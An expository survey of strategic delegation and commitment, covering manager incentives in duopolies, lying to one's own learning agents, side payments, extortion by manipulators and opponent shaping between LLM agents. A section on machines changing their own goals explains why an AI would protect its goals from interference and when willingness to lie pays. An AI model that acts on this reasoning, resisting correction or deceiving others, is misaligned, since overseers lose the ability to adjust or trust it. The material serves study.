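Two firms sell the same good, and the margin on each unit (price minus cost) is 30 minus the firms' total output. If firm 1 produces q₁ and firm 2 produces q₂, firm 1's profit is q₁(30 − q₁ − q₂). Its best response is q₁ = (30 − q₂)/2, and firm 2's is q₂ = (30 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold when each firm produces 10. The margin is then 10, and each firm earns 100.

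Now suppose owner 1 hires a manager and rewards the manager for profit plus a bonus of s for every unit produced. The manager wants to produce (30 + s − q₂)/2, which is s/2 more than before at any given output from firm 2. If firm 2 still maximises profit, the result is:

- q₁ = 10 + 2s/3
- q₂ = 10 − s/3
- margin per unit = 10 − s/3

Owner 1's profit is therefore (10 + 2s/3)(10 − s/3), which is highest when s is 7.5. Firm 1 then produces 15 and earns 112.5, while firm 2 cuts its output to 7.5 and earns 56.25. The firms would choose the same outputs if firm 1 could move first. The bonus need not raise the manager's total pay, because the owner can lower the fixed salary to compensate.

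Owner 2 can do the same. If owner 2 pays a bonus of s₂, owner 1's best bonus is (30 − s₂)/4, and likewise for owner 2. Both owners are choosing their best bonus when each pays 6.

| Who pays a bonus | Bonuses | Outputs | Margin per unit | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 10 | 100, 100 |
| Owner 1 only | 7.5, 0 | 15, 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5, 56.25 |
| Both owners | 6, 6 | 12, 12 | 6 | 72, 72 |

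The owners are now in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both would be better off if neither paid bonuses, but an owner who stopped while the other still paid 6 would earn 64 instead of 72. Customers benefit because output rises from 20 to 24 and the price falls by 4.

This analysis goes back to Vickers's *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987). Fershtman and Judd let owners reward managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. This has the same effect as a bonus for output, because a manager who cares partly about revenue gives less weight to costs. Sklivas likewise found that when firms with such managers compete in quantities, they behave more like firms in a perfectly competitive market.

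The bonus works only if the rival's manager knows about it and the owner cannot withdraw it. If owner 1 could withdraw the bonus, it would want to cut its output again, like the leading firm in the earlier example. Fershtman and Judd argue that firms rarely change managers' contracts and that rival managers would learn one another's incentives from experience.

An owner could also order its manager to produce a certain amount. If owner 1 orders an output of 10, its manager will not react to firm 2, so owner 2 gains nothing from a bonus and might as well order 10 too. Both then earn 100. When demand is certain, this is an equilibrium alongside the one with bonuses, and Fershtman and Judd expect owners to prefer the one with orders. Their case for bonuses therefore depends on uncertainty. An owner who does not yet know how strong demand will be wants a manager who can adapt output to it. But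 a manager with that freedom will also respond to the incentives of the other firm's manager, which gives the other owner a reason to distort those incentives.

Managers' incentives also depend on the number of firms. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it wants its manager to maximise profit. Fershtman and Judd prove that incentives also approach profit maximisation as the number of firms grows without limit. In the market above, the equilibrium bonus is 0 with one firm, 6 with two or three, and about 2.7 with ten.

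### When firms set prices

If firms compete by setting prices, the incentives are reversed. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each firm's sales are 40, minus 3 times its own margin, plus 2 times its rival's margin. When both maximise profit, each chooses a margin of 10, sells 30 units and earns 300.

Here an owner wants a manager who is less eager to sell. If both owners deduct about 2.67 from their managers' reward for every unit sold, the margins rise to 12, and each firm sells 28 units and earns 336. If only one owner does this, choosing the most profitable deduction, its profit still rises to about 305. The rival responds by raising its own price and earns even more, about 329.

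The difference comes from how a firm best responds to its rival. In the first market, a firm produces less when its rival produces more. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes, and a player gains by being aggressive because the other will back down. In the second market, a firm raises its price when its rival does. Prices are then strategic complements, and a player gains by showing restraint because the other will follow. Accordingly, Sklivas found that delegation makes price competition look more like collusion.

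Lecouteux extends this pattern to players who choose how much weight to give each other's payoffs. In symmetric games, under certain conditions, strategic complements lead to positive weights and strategic substitutes to negative ones. He illustrates this with two players who contribute to a shared project. Each player's payoff can be written as y + by²/2 − 2x², where y is the total contribution and x is the player's own.

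A contribution by one player makes the other's more valuable when b is positive and less valuable when b is negative. With b = 0.75, each player chooses to give the other's payoff a third of the weight it gives its own, and their true payoffs rise from 0.72 to about 1.11. With b = −3, each gives the other's payoff a weight of minus one third, and their true payoffs fall from 0.12 to about 0.11.

The pattern can be more complicated when firms choose quantities in two successive periods, a case Mujumdar and Pal study in *Strategic Managerial Incentives in a Two Period Cournot Duopoly*. If production costs stay the same or fall moderately, there is an equilibrium in which one owner tells its manager to maximise profit and the other tells its manager to maximise sales revenue. The first owner's firm becomes the leader and the second's becomes the follower.

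### Which contracts the owners can write

The result also depends on what owners can put in a contract. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, show that if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, the outcome is the same whether managers set prices or quantities. With linear demand and constant costs, owners have enough control if they can base each manager's reward on the firm's own profit and its rival's. In the quantity-setting market above, each owner would subtract a third of the rival's profit from its manager's reward. Each firm would then produce 11.25 and earn about 84, compared with 72 under output bonuses.

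Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, prove a much broader result, often called a folk theorem for delegation. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. They show that when all the contracts are common knowledge, every Pareto optimal outcome of a game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. (An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans are still best responses at every later stage, whatever happened before.)

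In the duopoly, for example, both firms could produce 7.5 and earn 112.5 each, the most each can earn if they share profits equally. An output bonus cannot sustain this outcome, because it gives a manager the same added incentive to produce whatever the other firm does, but contracts that made each manager's restraint depend on the other's could. The theorem therefore implies that delegation can lead to either fiercer competition or perfect collusion, depending on which contracts are available. It also makes the theory harder to test, because so many outcomes are consistent with it.

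In practice, owners may have little choice in the incentives they give their managers. Fershtman and Judd note that a firm knows much more about its own profit and sales than about its rival's. They add that paying a manager to raise a competitor's profit might be illegal, because it would so clearly be meant to help the firms collude.

*Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested whether real firms reward or penalise sales in managers' pay as the theory predicts, and the results did not confirm the predictions. The effects of profit and sales on pay varied significantly between firms and industries. Economists have also studied delegation in the laboratory, for example in *Strategic delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001). Lecouteux cites experiments suggesting that players gradually learn to make the best commitment available to them.

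### Software delegates

People who use software to trade or to bid for advertising space also choose a delegate's preferences, often by typing them into a form. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) ask whether these users should report their true preferences to their own agents. In their model, each user enters payoffs at the start, and the agents then play the same game many times. Each agent uses the payoffs it was given to learn to minimise regret, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout.

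Telling the truth can be a mistake, even though the agent tries to maximise whatever its user reports. One of their examples shows why. The table gives only Row's payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 4 |

If Row plays top, Column prefers right, which gives it 4 instead of 3. If Row plays bottom, Column gets 1 more from left than from right. Bottom is dominant for Row, so if both users tell the truth, Row's agent learns to play bottom, Column's agent learns to play left, and Row gets 2.

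Suppose Row's user reports that the outcome (top, left) is worth 5 rather than 1. The agents' average play then approaches the only equilibrium of the reported game, in which Row's agent plays top half the time and Column's agent plays left a quarter of the time. This is worth 3 by Row's true payoffs. As the reported value increases further, the share of the time that Column's agent plays left approaches zero, and Row's true payoff approaches 3.5.

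Column's user can respond by exaggerating too, reporting that top and left is worth almost 4 instead of 3. If both users lie like this, the agents almost always play top and right. Row then gets about 3 and Column about 4, which is better for both than telling the truth.

The owners in the duopoly had to make their managers' contracts known, but these users do not have to show anyone else the payoffs they report to their agents. Column's agent sees only that Row's agent often plays top, and it learns to respond. Row's misreport therefore acts as a commitment as long as Row's agent keeps acting on it and Column's agent keeps learning.

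Kolumbus and Nisan consider two-player games where one player has a dominant strategy and the Stackelberg outcome differs from the outcome under truthful reports. They prove that in every such game, the player with the dominant strategy has a reason to lie to its own agent if users can misreport freely enough. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not such a game, because a leader who knew that the other player would defect in any case would defect too.

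They find the same pattern as the 1987 papers when firms use learning agents to choose quantities. Understating the unit cost by 7.5 has the same effect as paying a manager a bonus of 7.5. In their example, each firm earns 1/36 if both report their costs truthfully and 1/50 if both understate them, while a firm that understates its costs alone earns 1/32. These are the earlier profits of 100, 72 and 112.5 divided by 3,600.

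A firm with much lower costs than its competitor can sometimes understate them so far that the competitor's agent stops producing. The lower-cost firm then earns at least as much as it would if both reported truthfully. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium in these markets only if at least one firm would produce nothing anyway, or if both have costs of zero and so cannot report anything lower.

Lying does not help in the long run when the players' interests are opposed. Kolumbus and Nisan study variants of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In one example, truthful reports give the players 1/5 and 1/3. The first player can raise its payoff to 1/3 by lying alone, and the second can raise its own to 2/5. But when each chooses its best lie in response to the other's, they get 1/5 and 1/3 again. Kolumbus and Nisan prove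 that such mutual lying leads back to the truthful payoffs in all two-by-two games of this kind.

The same authors found that having learning agents bid repeatedly for their users reverses the incentives to be truthful in two kinds of auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so people bidding directly have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. Users of learning agents, however, gain by misreporting their values to the agents. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so people bidding directly would bid less than the item is worth to them, but users prefer to tell their agents the truth.

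### When each delegate is faithful

In all these examples, principals gain by using a delegate whose goals differ from their own. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), study how well a group of principals does when each has an agent that may or may not share its goals. They describe a delegation game as two games with the same actions. The agents' payoffs determine what happens, and the principals' payoffs determine how good the result is.

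In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The cars care about speed and comfort, so the motorway is dominant for both. They both take it, and their passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3. But the first passenger likes the beachfront. If the first car shared its passenger's preferences, it would take the beachfront road to avoid a crowded motorway. The second car would still take the motorway, and the passengers would get 4 and 6.

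Sourbut and colleagues call this a problem of control, as distinct from problems of cooperation between the agents. They prove that solving the control problem does not guarantee the principals a good outcome. In some games, the only equilibrium loses the principals almost all the welfare at stake, even though each agent shares its principal's preferences perfectly and plays its best response. Delegates who share their principals' preferences will defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, just as the principals would.

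They do not focus on how principals choose agents in response to one another, but the duopoly suggests that better control over agents' goals would not necessarily help there, because an owner with perfect control over its manager's goals would still choose a manager who produces too much. It is an open question whether delegating to AI will make people cooperate more or less. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying this through simulations and experiments with people and AI agents.

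### Machines that change their own goals

An AI system might one day be able to rewrite its own utility function, but the usual argument is that it would try hard not to. Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and considers changing its goal to making thumbtacks. It still wants paperclips when it decides, so it judges the change by how many paperclips would result. A future self that wanted thumbtacks would make fewer paperclips, so the AI keeps its goal and protects it from interference. The argument applies to almost any goal and is part of a theory that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro began to develop in 2008.

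Omohundro also noted exceptions. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) quotes his observation that an agent may want to change its utility function to make its threats credible. The agent might add a term that favours revenge even when revenge would leave it worse off, and then reveal this to an opponent. The opponent might decide not to attack if it believed the agent.

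Miller and colleagues set out three conditions that they expect to account for most cases in which an AI would want to make such a change:

1. The AI expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes to a new one.
2. The AI cares about how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

They expect the first condition to hold, as a rule, only if the other two do. The first can hold when others respond to the AI's goal itself, because then it is not enough for the AI to keep its old goal and act as if it had the new one. For example, an AI that promises to reward someone for a favour has no reason to give the reward once it has received the favour. If the other person can see that, they will not do the favour. The AI has to become an agent that would want to give the reward, just as the dishonest partner in the investment example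 has to acquire a conscience.

Being willing to lie is sometimes more useful than being honest. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if it cannot tell whether the castle is strong. An AI that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence reveals a weak castle. To use invented numbers, if the AI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, the honest AI loses 5 on average. An AI known to be willing to lie cannot convince the attacker of anything, so it is always raided and loses 2.

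The argument that agents protect their goals and the argument that they may change them use the same test, which is whether a change serves the agent's current goals. The arguments differ in what they assume about the agent's surroundings. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its goals, much as a monopolist has no reason to distort its manager's incentives. They expect some changes if the AI has to worry about a few other powerful agents. If many AIs are competing to survive, they think each might, under certain plausible conditions, give up almost all of its original goals for ones that make others treat it well.

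That last prediction is the most speculative, but the duopoly shows how such pressure can work. Each owner gains by distorting its manager's goals, whatever the other owner does, but when both do it, each earns 72 instead of 100. Agents that change their goals for good strategic reasons can likewise all end up worse off, as judged by their original goals.

Even so, an AI that meets all three conditions has reasons to be cautious about changing its preferences. Others may doubt that the change is real, because the AI would do even better by faking it. A change also leaves later decisions to an agent with different goals. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and both adopt the goal of making both products to gain each other's trust. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens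 war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The AI that originally wanted paperclips now wants to rid the universe of them, even though each of its two changes was an improvement by the goals it had at the time.

The AI could have guarded against this when it made the first change, by adding a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But its partner joined the alliance because it had come to care about thumbtacks. The more influence the old goal keeps over later changes, the less reason the partner has to trust the new one.

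## Changing another player's payoffs with promises and payments

Changing one's own preferences helps only if other players respond well to the change. A player with money can influence them more directly, by promising to pay them for behaving differently. Suppose a factory earns 10 if it runs at night and 8 if it closes at night, and the noise costs its neighbour 5. If the neighbour promises to pay 3 for closing, the factory gets 11 instead of 10 by closing, so it closes. The neighbour pays 3 to avoid losing 5.

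The promise changes how much money the factory's owner gets with each action, but not how much the owner values money. The payment counts towards the owner's true payoff because the owner would always have been glad of the money. If the neighbour had instead changed the owner's underlying tastes, for instance by giving the owner a love of silence, the satisfaction from that new taste would not count.

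The neighbour's promise has to be binding, because the neighbour would rather keep the 3 once the factory has closed. Unlike a threat, a promise tends to cost money when it works, but some promises work without costing anything.

### Promises from outside the game

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2003) ask how little an outsider can pay to steer a game. The outsider can only promise the players payments that depend on what they all do. It cannot change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. It must be able to see the players' actions, and the players must believe that it will pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz otherwise assume only that no player uses a dominated action. An action is dominated if some other action never does worse and sometimes does better.

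Let Uᵢ(x) be player i's payoff from outcome x, and let Vᵢ(x) ≥ 0 be the payment that the outsider promises player i if x occurs. The players then play the game with payoffs U + V. The promises V are a k-implementation of a set of desired outcomes if they meet two conditions:

1. Whenever all the players avoid dominated actions in the new game, the outcome is in the desired set.
2. The outsider's total payment in any such outcome is at most k.

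Promised payments for outcomes that the players will not reach do not count towards k. For a single desired outcome z, in a finite game where every player has at least two actions, the lowest possible k is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

The expression in brackets is what player i would gain by switching from zᵢ to xᵢ while everyone else plays their part in z. The outsider must pay each player at least the largest such gain, or the player would switch. To make zᵢ dominant, the outsider must also promise enough to cover every case where the others do something else. These promises can be as large as necessary, because the other players also have dominant actions, so those cases never arise.

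In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by switching alone, so the price is zero. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the converse also holds, so an outsider can secure an outcome for free only if it is already an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, suppose the outsider promises 4 to anyone who hunts stag alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 4, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |

The promise removes the risk that kept the hunters from cooperating, because hunting stag now yields 4 whatever the other hunter does, while hunting hare yields 3. Both hunt stag, and the outsider pays nothing because neither hunts it alone.

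The outsider could also keep the hunters in the worse equilibrium without paying anything. It could promise 2 to anyone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag. Hunting hare would then yield 5 if the other hunts stag and 3 if the other hunts hare, while hunting stag would yield 4 and 0. Hare is better in both cases, so both hunters choose it, and neither meets the condition for payment.

Free promises can also determine which player gets the larger payoff in an unequal equilibrium. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two users choose between a fast line, worth 6 to a user who has it alone, and a slow line, worth 4. If they choose the same line, each gets half its value. The outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast line and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast line is then dominant for the first user and the slow line for the second, so they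 choose different lines and the outsider pays nothing.

Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the outsider has to pay for it. Each player would gain 2 by defecting against a cooperator, which makes the price 2 per player, or 4 in total. At exactly that price, a player is indifferent when the other cooperates. Slightly more gives it a strict preference. With a promise of 2.1 for cooperating, the game becomes:

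| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5.1, 5.1 | 2.1, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 2.1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is dominant for both players, and the outsider pays 4.2. The outsider could get just one player to cooperate for much less, by promising Row just over 2 for cooperating with a cooperator and just over 1 for cooperating with a defector. Row will then cooperate and Column will still defect, so the outsider pays only about 1. Excluding the payment, the players' joint payoff rises from 2 to 5, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation. But Column gets the whole gain, and Row still ends up with about 1, including the payment.

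An outsider who would accept any of several outcomes has to work out which promises would bring about one of them at the lowest cost. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that this problem is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

### When one of the players makes the promise

The party making promises may also be a player in the game. Anderson, Shoham and Altman studied this case in 2010 and called it internal implementation. According to *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, they looked for the promises that give the paying player the highest payoff it can guarantee itself with a single definite action.

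In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Row promises Column 2.1 for cooperating if Row cooperates too, and 1.1 for cooperating if Row defects. Cooperation is now dominant for Column, and Row defects, pays 1.1 and keeps 3.9. Without the promise, Row could guarantee itself only 1. Column gets 1.1, barely more than before. An outsider who wanted mutual cooperation would have used its money to make both players cooperate, but Row has no reason to pay for its own cooperation.

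*Computing Optimal Commitments* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld) studies a leader who can commit to payments and to an action at the same time, including an action chosen at random with fixed probabilities. In one example, the leader needs both kinds of commitment. The leader chooses top or bottom, the follower chooses left, middle or right, and the leader's payoff comes first.

| Follower's choice | Leader plays top | Leader plays bottom |
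|---|---|---|
| **Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Bottom is dominant for the leader, so the follower chooses middle and the leader gets 0. The leader wants the follower to choose left. If it uses payments alone, it has to pay 2 to make left as good as middle, which cancels its gain. If it commits to a random choice between top and bottom but pays nothing, the follower will never prefer left, because right is as good against top and better against bottom.

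Now suppose the leader commits to playing top a third of the time and bottom two thirds of the time, and promises to pay 1 if the outcome is bottom and left. The follower's average payoffs are:

- left: ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 1 = ⅔
- middle: ⅓ × (−2) + ⅔ × 2 = ⅔
- right: ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 1 = ⅔

The follower is indifferent and, by assumption, does what the leader prefers. The leader could pay slightly more to make left strictly better. The leader gets ⅓ × (−1) + ⅔ × (2 − 1) = ⅓.

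Playing top lowers the leader's payoff, but it also makes middle less attractive to the follower, which reduces the payment needed to get the follower to play left. If the leader plays top with probability p, its average payoff before payments is 2 − 3p, and the follower's payoff from middle is 2 − 4p. As p rises, the necessary payment therefore falls faster than the leader's payoff, so the leader gains overall. At p = ⅓, right becomes the follower's best alternative to left. The follower's payoff from right, 1 − p, falls more slowly than the leader's payoff, so raising p further leaves the leader worse off.

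With two players, a leader that commits to a definite action can find its best promise easily. For each outcome, it calculates the follower's largest gain from switching, subtracts that amount from its own payoff, and picks the outcome with the largest result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this would leave the leader with 1 from mutual cooperation but 4 from defecting against a cooperator. With two or more followers, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that finding the best commitment is NP-hard, even if the leader has only one action. The problem becomes tractable if the leader can also send the followers signals that coordinate their choices.

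### When every player can make promises

If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can make promises, it might seem easy for them to cooperate. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2.1 for cooperating:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2.1, 2.9 |
| **Defect** | 2.9, 2.1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is dominant, and when both players cooperate, the payments cancel out. This fits the economist Ronald Coase's influential 1960 argument that people who can bargain freely over how their actions affect one another should reach an efficient result.

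Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, final version 2005) shows that this reasoning can fail even if contracts are free and fully binding and everyone knows all the payoffs. In its model, the players announce their promises at the same time and then play the game. The matching promises are not an equilibrium, because Row can do better by promising instead to return the 2.1 whenever Row cooperates, which cancels Column's promise, and to pay Column 1.1 for cooperating. Row then defects, Column cooperates, and Row gets 3.9 instead of 3. Column has the same opportunity.

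Jackson and Wilkie test outcomes against each player's "solo payoff", the most the player could guarantee itself if it alone could make promises. Since a player can always cancel the other's promises and add its own, a two-player game can settle on an outcome only if each player gets at least its solo payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the solo payoff is effectively 4, because Row can get as close to 4 as it likes by paying just over 1. The players cannot both get 4, because they never have more than 6 between them, so no pair of definite promises is stable. In the similar game that Jackson and Wilkie analyse, every equilibrium is inefficient and involves players choosing their promises at random.

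The result is better in the Stag Hunt. Either hunter can promise to pay the other 4 if the other hunts stag alone, which makes stag dominant for the other, and then hunt stag too. Each hunter's solo payoff is therefore 4, so the equilibrium in which both hunt stag passes the test but the one in which both hunt hare fails.

Promises can also destroy an efficient equilibrium that the players could have reached without them:

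| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Up and left is an equilibrium with the highest total payoff, 4. But Row could make centre dominant for Column by promising to pay Column for choosing it, with a large payment if Row plays up or down and a tiny one if Row plays middle. Row would then play middle and get almost 3. Column could likewise use promises to bring about down and right. Each player's solo payoff is 3, so up and left does not survive.

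These failures happen because each player uses its promises to get the outcome it likes best, which may not be the one with the highest total payoff. Jackson and Wilkie find that promises lead to efficiency in some games about shared resources and some in which firms set prices, but not in many others, including those in which players contribute voluntarily to a public good or firms choose how much to produce.

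Restricting the promises players can make may improve the result. Earlier researchers found that offers to match other people's contributions lead to efficient outcomes, but in their models a player could pay only in proportion to what others did. This rules out Row's trick above, which requires a payment that depends on Row's own action. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, players who take turns making binding offers can sustain more of a certain type of efficiency than players who make their offers simultaneously.

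### The trust and money behind a promise

The promise in the Stag Hunt costs nothing only if the hunters believe the outsider would pay. If they think it would pay with probability q, hunting stag alone is worth 4q on average, so stag is dominant only if q is at least three quarters. The outsider may also find it hard to build a reputation for paying, because hunters who cooperate never see it pay anyone.

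In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outsider has to pay every time its promise works, so the players can learn from experience whether the promise is reliable. But the outsider also has a reason to default every time, because the players have already cooperated by the time payment is due.

A party that will never have to pay still needs enough money to make its promise believable. If the hunters know that the outsider has only 2, it cannot credibly promise 4. But it can promise 2 to a lone stag hunter, which makes hunting stag worthwhile when the chance that the other hunter does so exceeds one half, instead of three quarters.

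Jackson and Wilkie mention that reputation, the courts, or a bond held by a third party can make promises binding. They note that courts may not enforce a promise that depends only on the promiser's own action, because the other side has given nothing in return. A "smart contract" on a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers) can hold the money and release it automatically when the contract's conditions are met.

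Someone must also be able to verify what the players did. An outsider who sees only the players' actions cannot tell whether a player chose at random with the right probabilities. Monderer and Tennenholtz point out that a system administrator who runs users' programs could check the code directly. In that case, an equilibrium in which players randomise also costs nothing to secure.

### Manipulators who charge for restraint

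A binding promise can be used for extortion, even if all it offers the target is extra money. Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023), in *Game Manipulators*, illustrate this with the following game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Bottom is dominant for Row, Column responds by playing right, and each gets 10. An outsider makes Row a binding offer. Either Row pays the outsider 3, or the outsider will pay 2 to Row whenever Row plays top.

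If Row declines, top becomes dominant, because it yields 6 rather than 5 against left and 11 rather than 10 against right. Column can see this and switches to left, so Row gets 6. If Row accepts, the game doesn't change, and Row gets 10, which leaves 7 after the fee. Row should therefore pay to avoid the subsidy. The outsider could charge any fee below 4, the difference between 10 and 6.

Row cannot commit to ignoring the 2. If Column believed that Row would play bottom regardless, Row could decline the offer and still get 10. As Schelling's example in the first section showed, a promise can leave its recipient worse off, and the manipulator here makes money from this.

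Row can defend itself by declining the offer and promising to pay 2 to Column for playing right. Column then gets 15 from right and 14 from left, so it plays right. Row gets 9 from the game and 2 from the manipulator, pays 2 to Column, and ends up with 9. The manipulator loses 2 and would have done better not to intervene.

A second manipulator can extort the first in the same way. It demands 2 from the first manipulator and threatens, if refused, to offer Column a payment of 2 for playing right if Row declines. Row would then get 11 by declining, so it would refuse to pay the first manipulator anything. The first manipulator should therefore pay the second 2 out of its expected fee of 3.

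This reasoning assumes that players look ahead. Ramírez and colleagues also simulated players who learn from repeated play, gradually favouring whichever actions have done well. Given the original offer, Row learned to decline it and play top, which does better on average against the replies Column tries early on. Column learned to play left. Row ended up with 6, less than the 7 it would have had after paying the fee, but the manipulator lost 2 instead of gaining 3.

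If Column makes the offer itself, it gains either way. It gets 13 if Row pays the fee. If Row declines, Column gets 14 from the game and pays 2, leaving it with 12, which is more than the original 10.

### Paying agents that learn

To calculate the right payment, the payer has to know what the other players want. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a principal can use payments to find this out. The agents in the model play the same game many times and learn to minimise regret, like the software delegates in the previous section. The principal sees how they play but at first knows only the range in which their utilities lie.

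Raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it does not work reliably with a learning agent, because the agent's behaviour depends on everything it has experienced, including earlier payments. The agent may not switch until long after the payment has become large enough.

Zhang and colleagues instead have the principal act as if it were the agent's opponent in a zero-sum game. Suppose action A is worth 0.3 more to the agent than action B, and the principal divides a fixed total of 2 between payments for the two actions. After each round, it moves some of the payment away from the action the agent favoured. While the agent favours A, the payment for A falls. If it falls too far, the agent starts to favour B and the payment for A rises again. Over time, the payments average about 0.85 for A and 1.15 for B. At those payments the agent is indifferent, so the principal can infer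 from the gap of 0.3 how much more the agent values A.

This method works for any learning algorithm that keeps regret low, and the principal doesn't need to know which one the agent uses. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many rounds. The principal can learn only how much better one action is for the agent than another, because a bonus the agent received regardless of its action would not affect its behaviour. Those differences are enough to work out the game's equilibria.

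With several agents, the value of an action to one agent depends on what the others do. The principal therefore studies one agent at a time. It tells each of the others which action to take, pays them well for doing so, and repeats this for every combination of their actions. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of agents. The principal must also tell each agent what to do through private signals, and the agents must learn separately for each signal. Otherwise, what an agent had learned in earlier stages could delay its response in later ones. Whether payments alone would be enough is an open question.

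Once the principal has estimated the agents' utility functions, it can steer them to the outcome worth the most to it after payments. It recommends an action to each agent and pays slightly more than its estimates require, in case they are wrong. It also promises a larger payment to any agent that follows its recommendation when others do not. As in the Stag Hunt, this promise insures agents against one another's mistakes, and the principal rarely has to make the larger payment once they have learned to comply. In the long run, the principal does as well on average as the best equilibrium with payments allows. Zhang and colleagues prove that against some low-regret agents, even a principal that knew the whole game from the start could do no better.

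An earlier line of work had agents learn what payments to offer by trial and error. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a neural network that decides how much to reward other agents for their actions. After the recipients have learned from the rewards, the giver checks how their new behaviour affects its own results, counts the payments as a cost, and adjusts them.

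They tested this in a game where one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1. Ordinary learning agents failed to cooperate. Agents that could give rewards as one of their ordinary actions succeeded only some of the time, because a reward affects the recipient's behaviour in later episodes, so the giver's results for the current episode don't include the benefit. The agents with a separate reward network came close to the best possible total of 9. In a larger game about collecting apples and cleaning a river, one agent learned to clean while the other gathered apples and rewarded the cleaner.

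In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents learned to cooperate. But when Yang and colleagues paired one of them with an ordinary learner, the agent paid the learner to cooperate and then defected itself, as Row does when it alone can make promises.

### Influencing a learner through play

An agent can also influence what another agent learns without offering it payment, which researchers call opponent shaping. The shaper uses its ordinary actions in the game to make some of the other agent's choices turn out well and others badly, so that the other agent learns to behave as the shaper wants. The other agent's utility function stays the same, but the shaper changes the experience from which the agent learns how to maximise it.

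Early methods, beginning with a 2018 algorithm called LOLA, calculated how the shaper's behaviour would change the opponent's next learning step, which required detailed knowledge of the opponent's learning process. Later methods let the shaper learn how it influences the opponent by playing through the opponent's training many times, so the shaper must be able to reset the opponent repeatedly.

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) avoids both requirements by changing the shaper's own preferences. Its "Reciprocator" keeps a running balance of how much another agent has helped or harmed it, compared with what it would normally expect. It gets an extra internal reward for helping an agent that has helped it and for harming one that has harmed it. A self-interested learner that plays with a Reciprocator then learns that cooperating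 brings it more reward. This combines shaping with a method from the previous section, since the designer gives a delegate a preference for reciprocity to change how others behave.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested shaping with language models by training two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to play repeated games against each other. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, using a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, so it could learn how its play affected the other copy's later behaviour.

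| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

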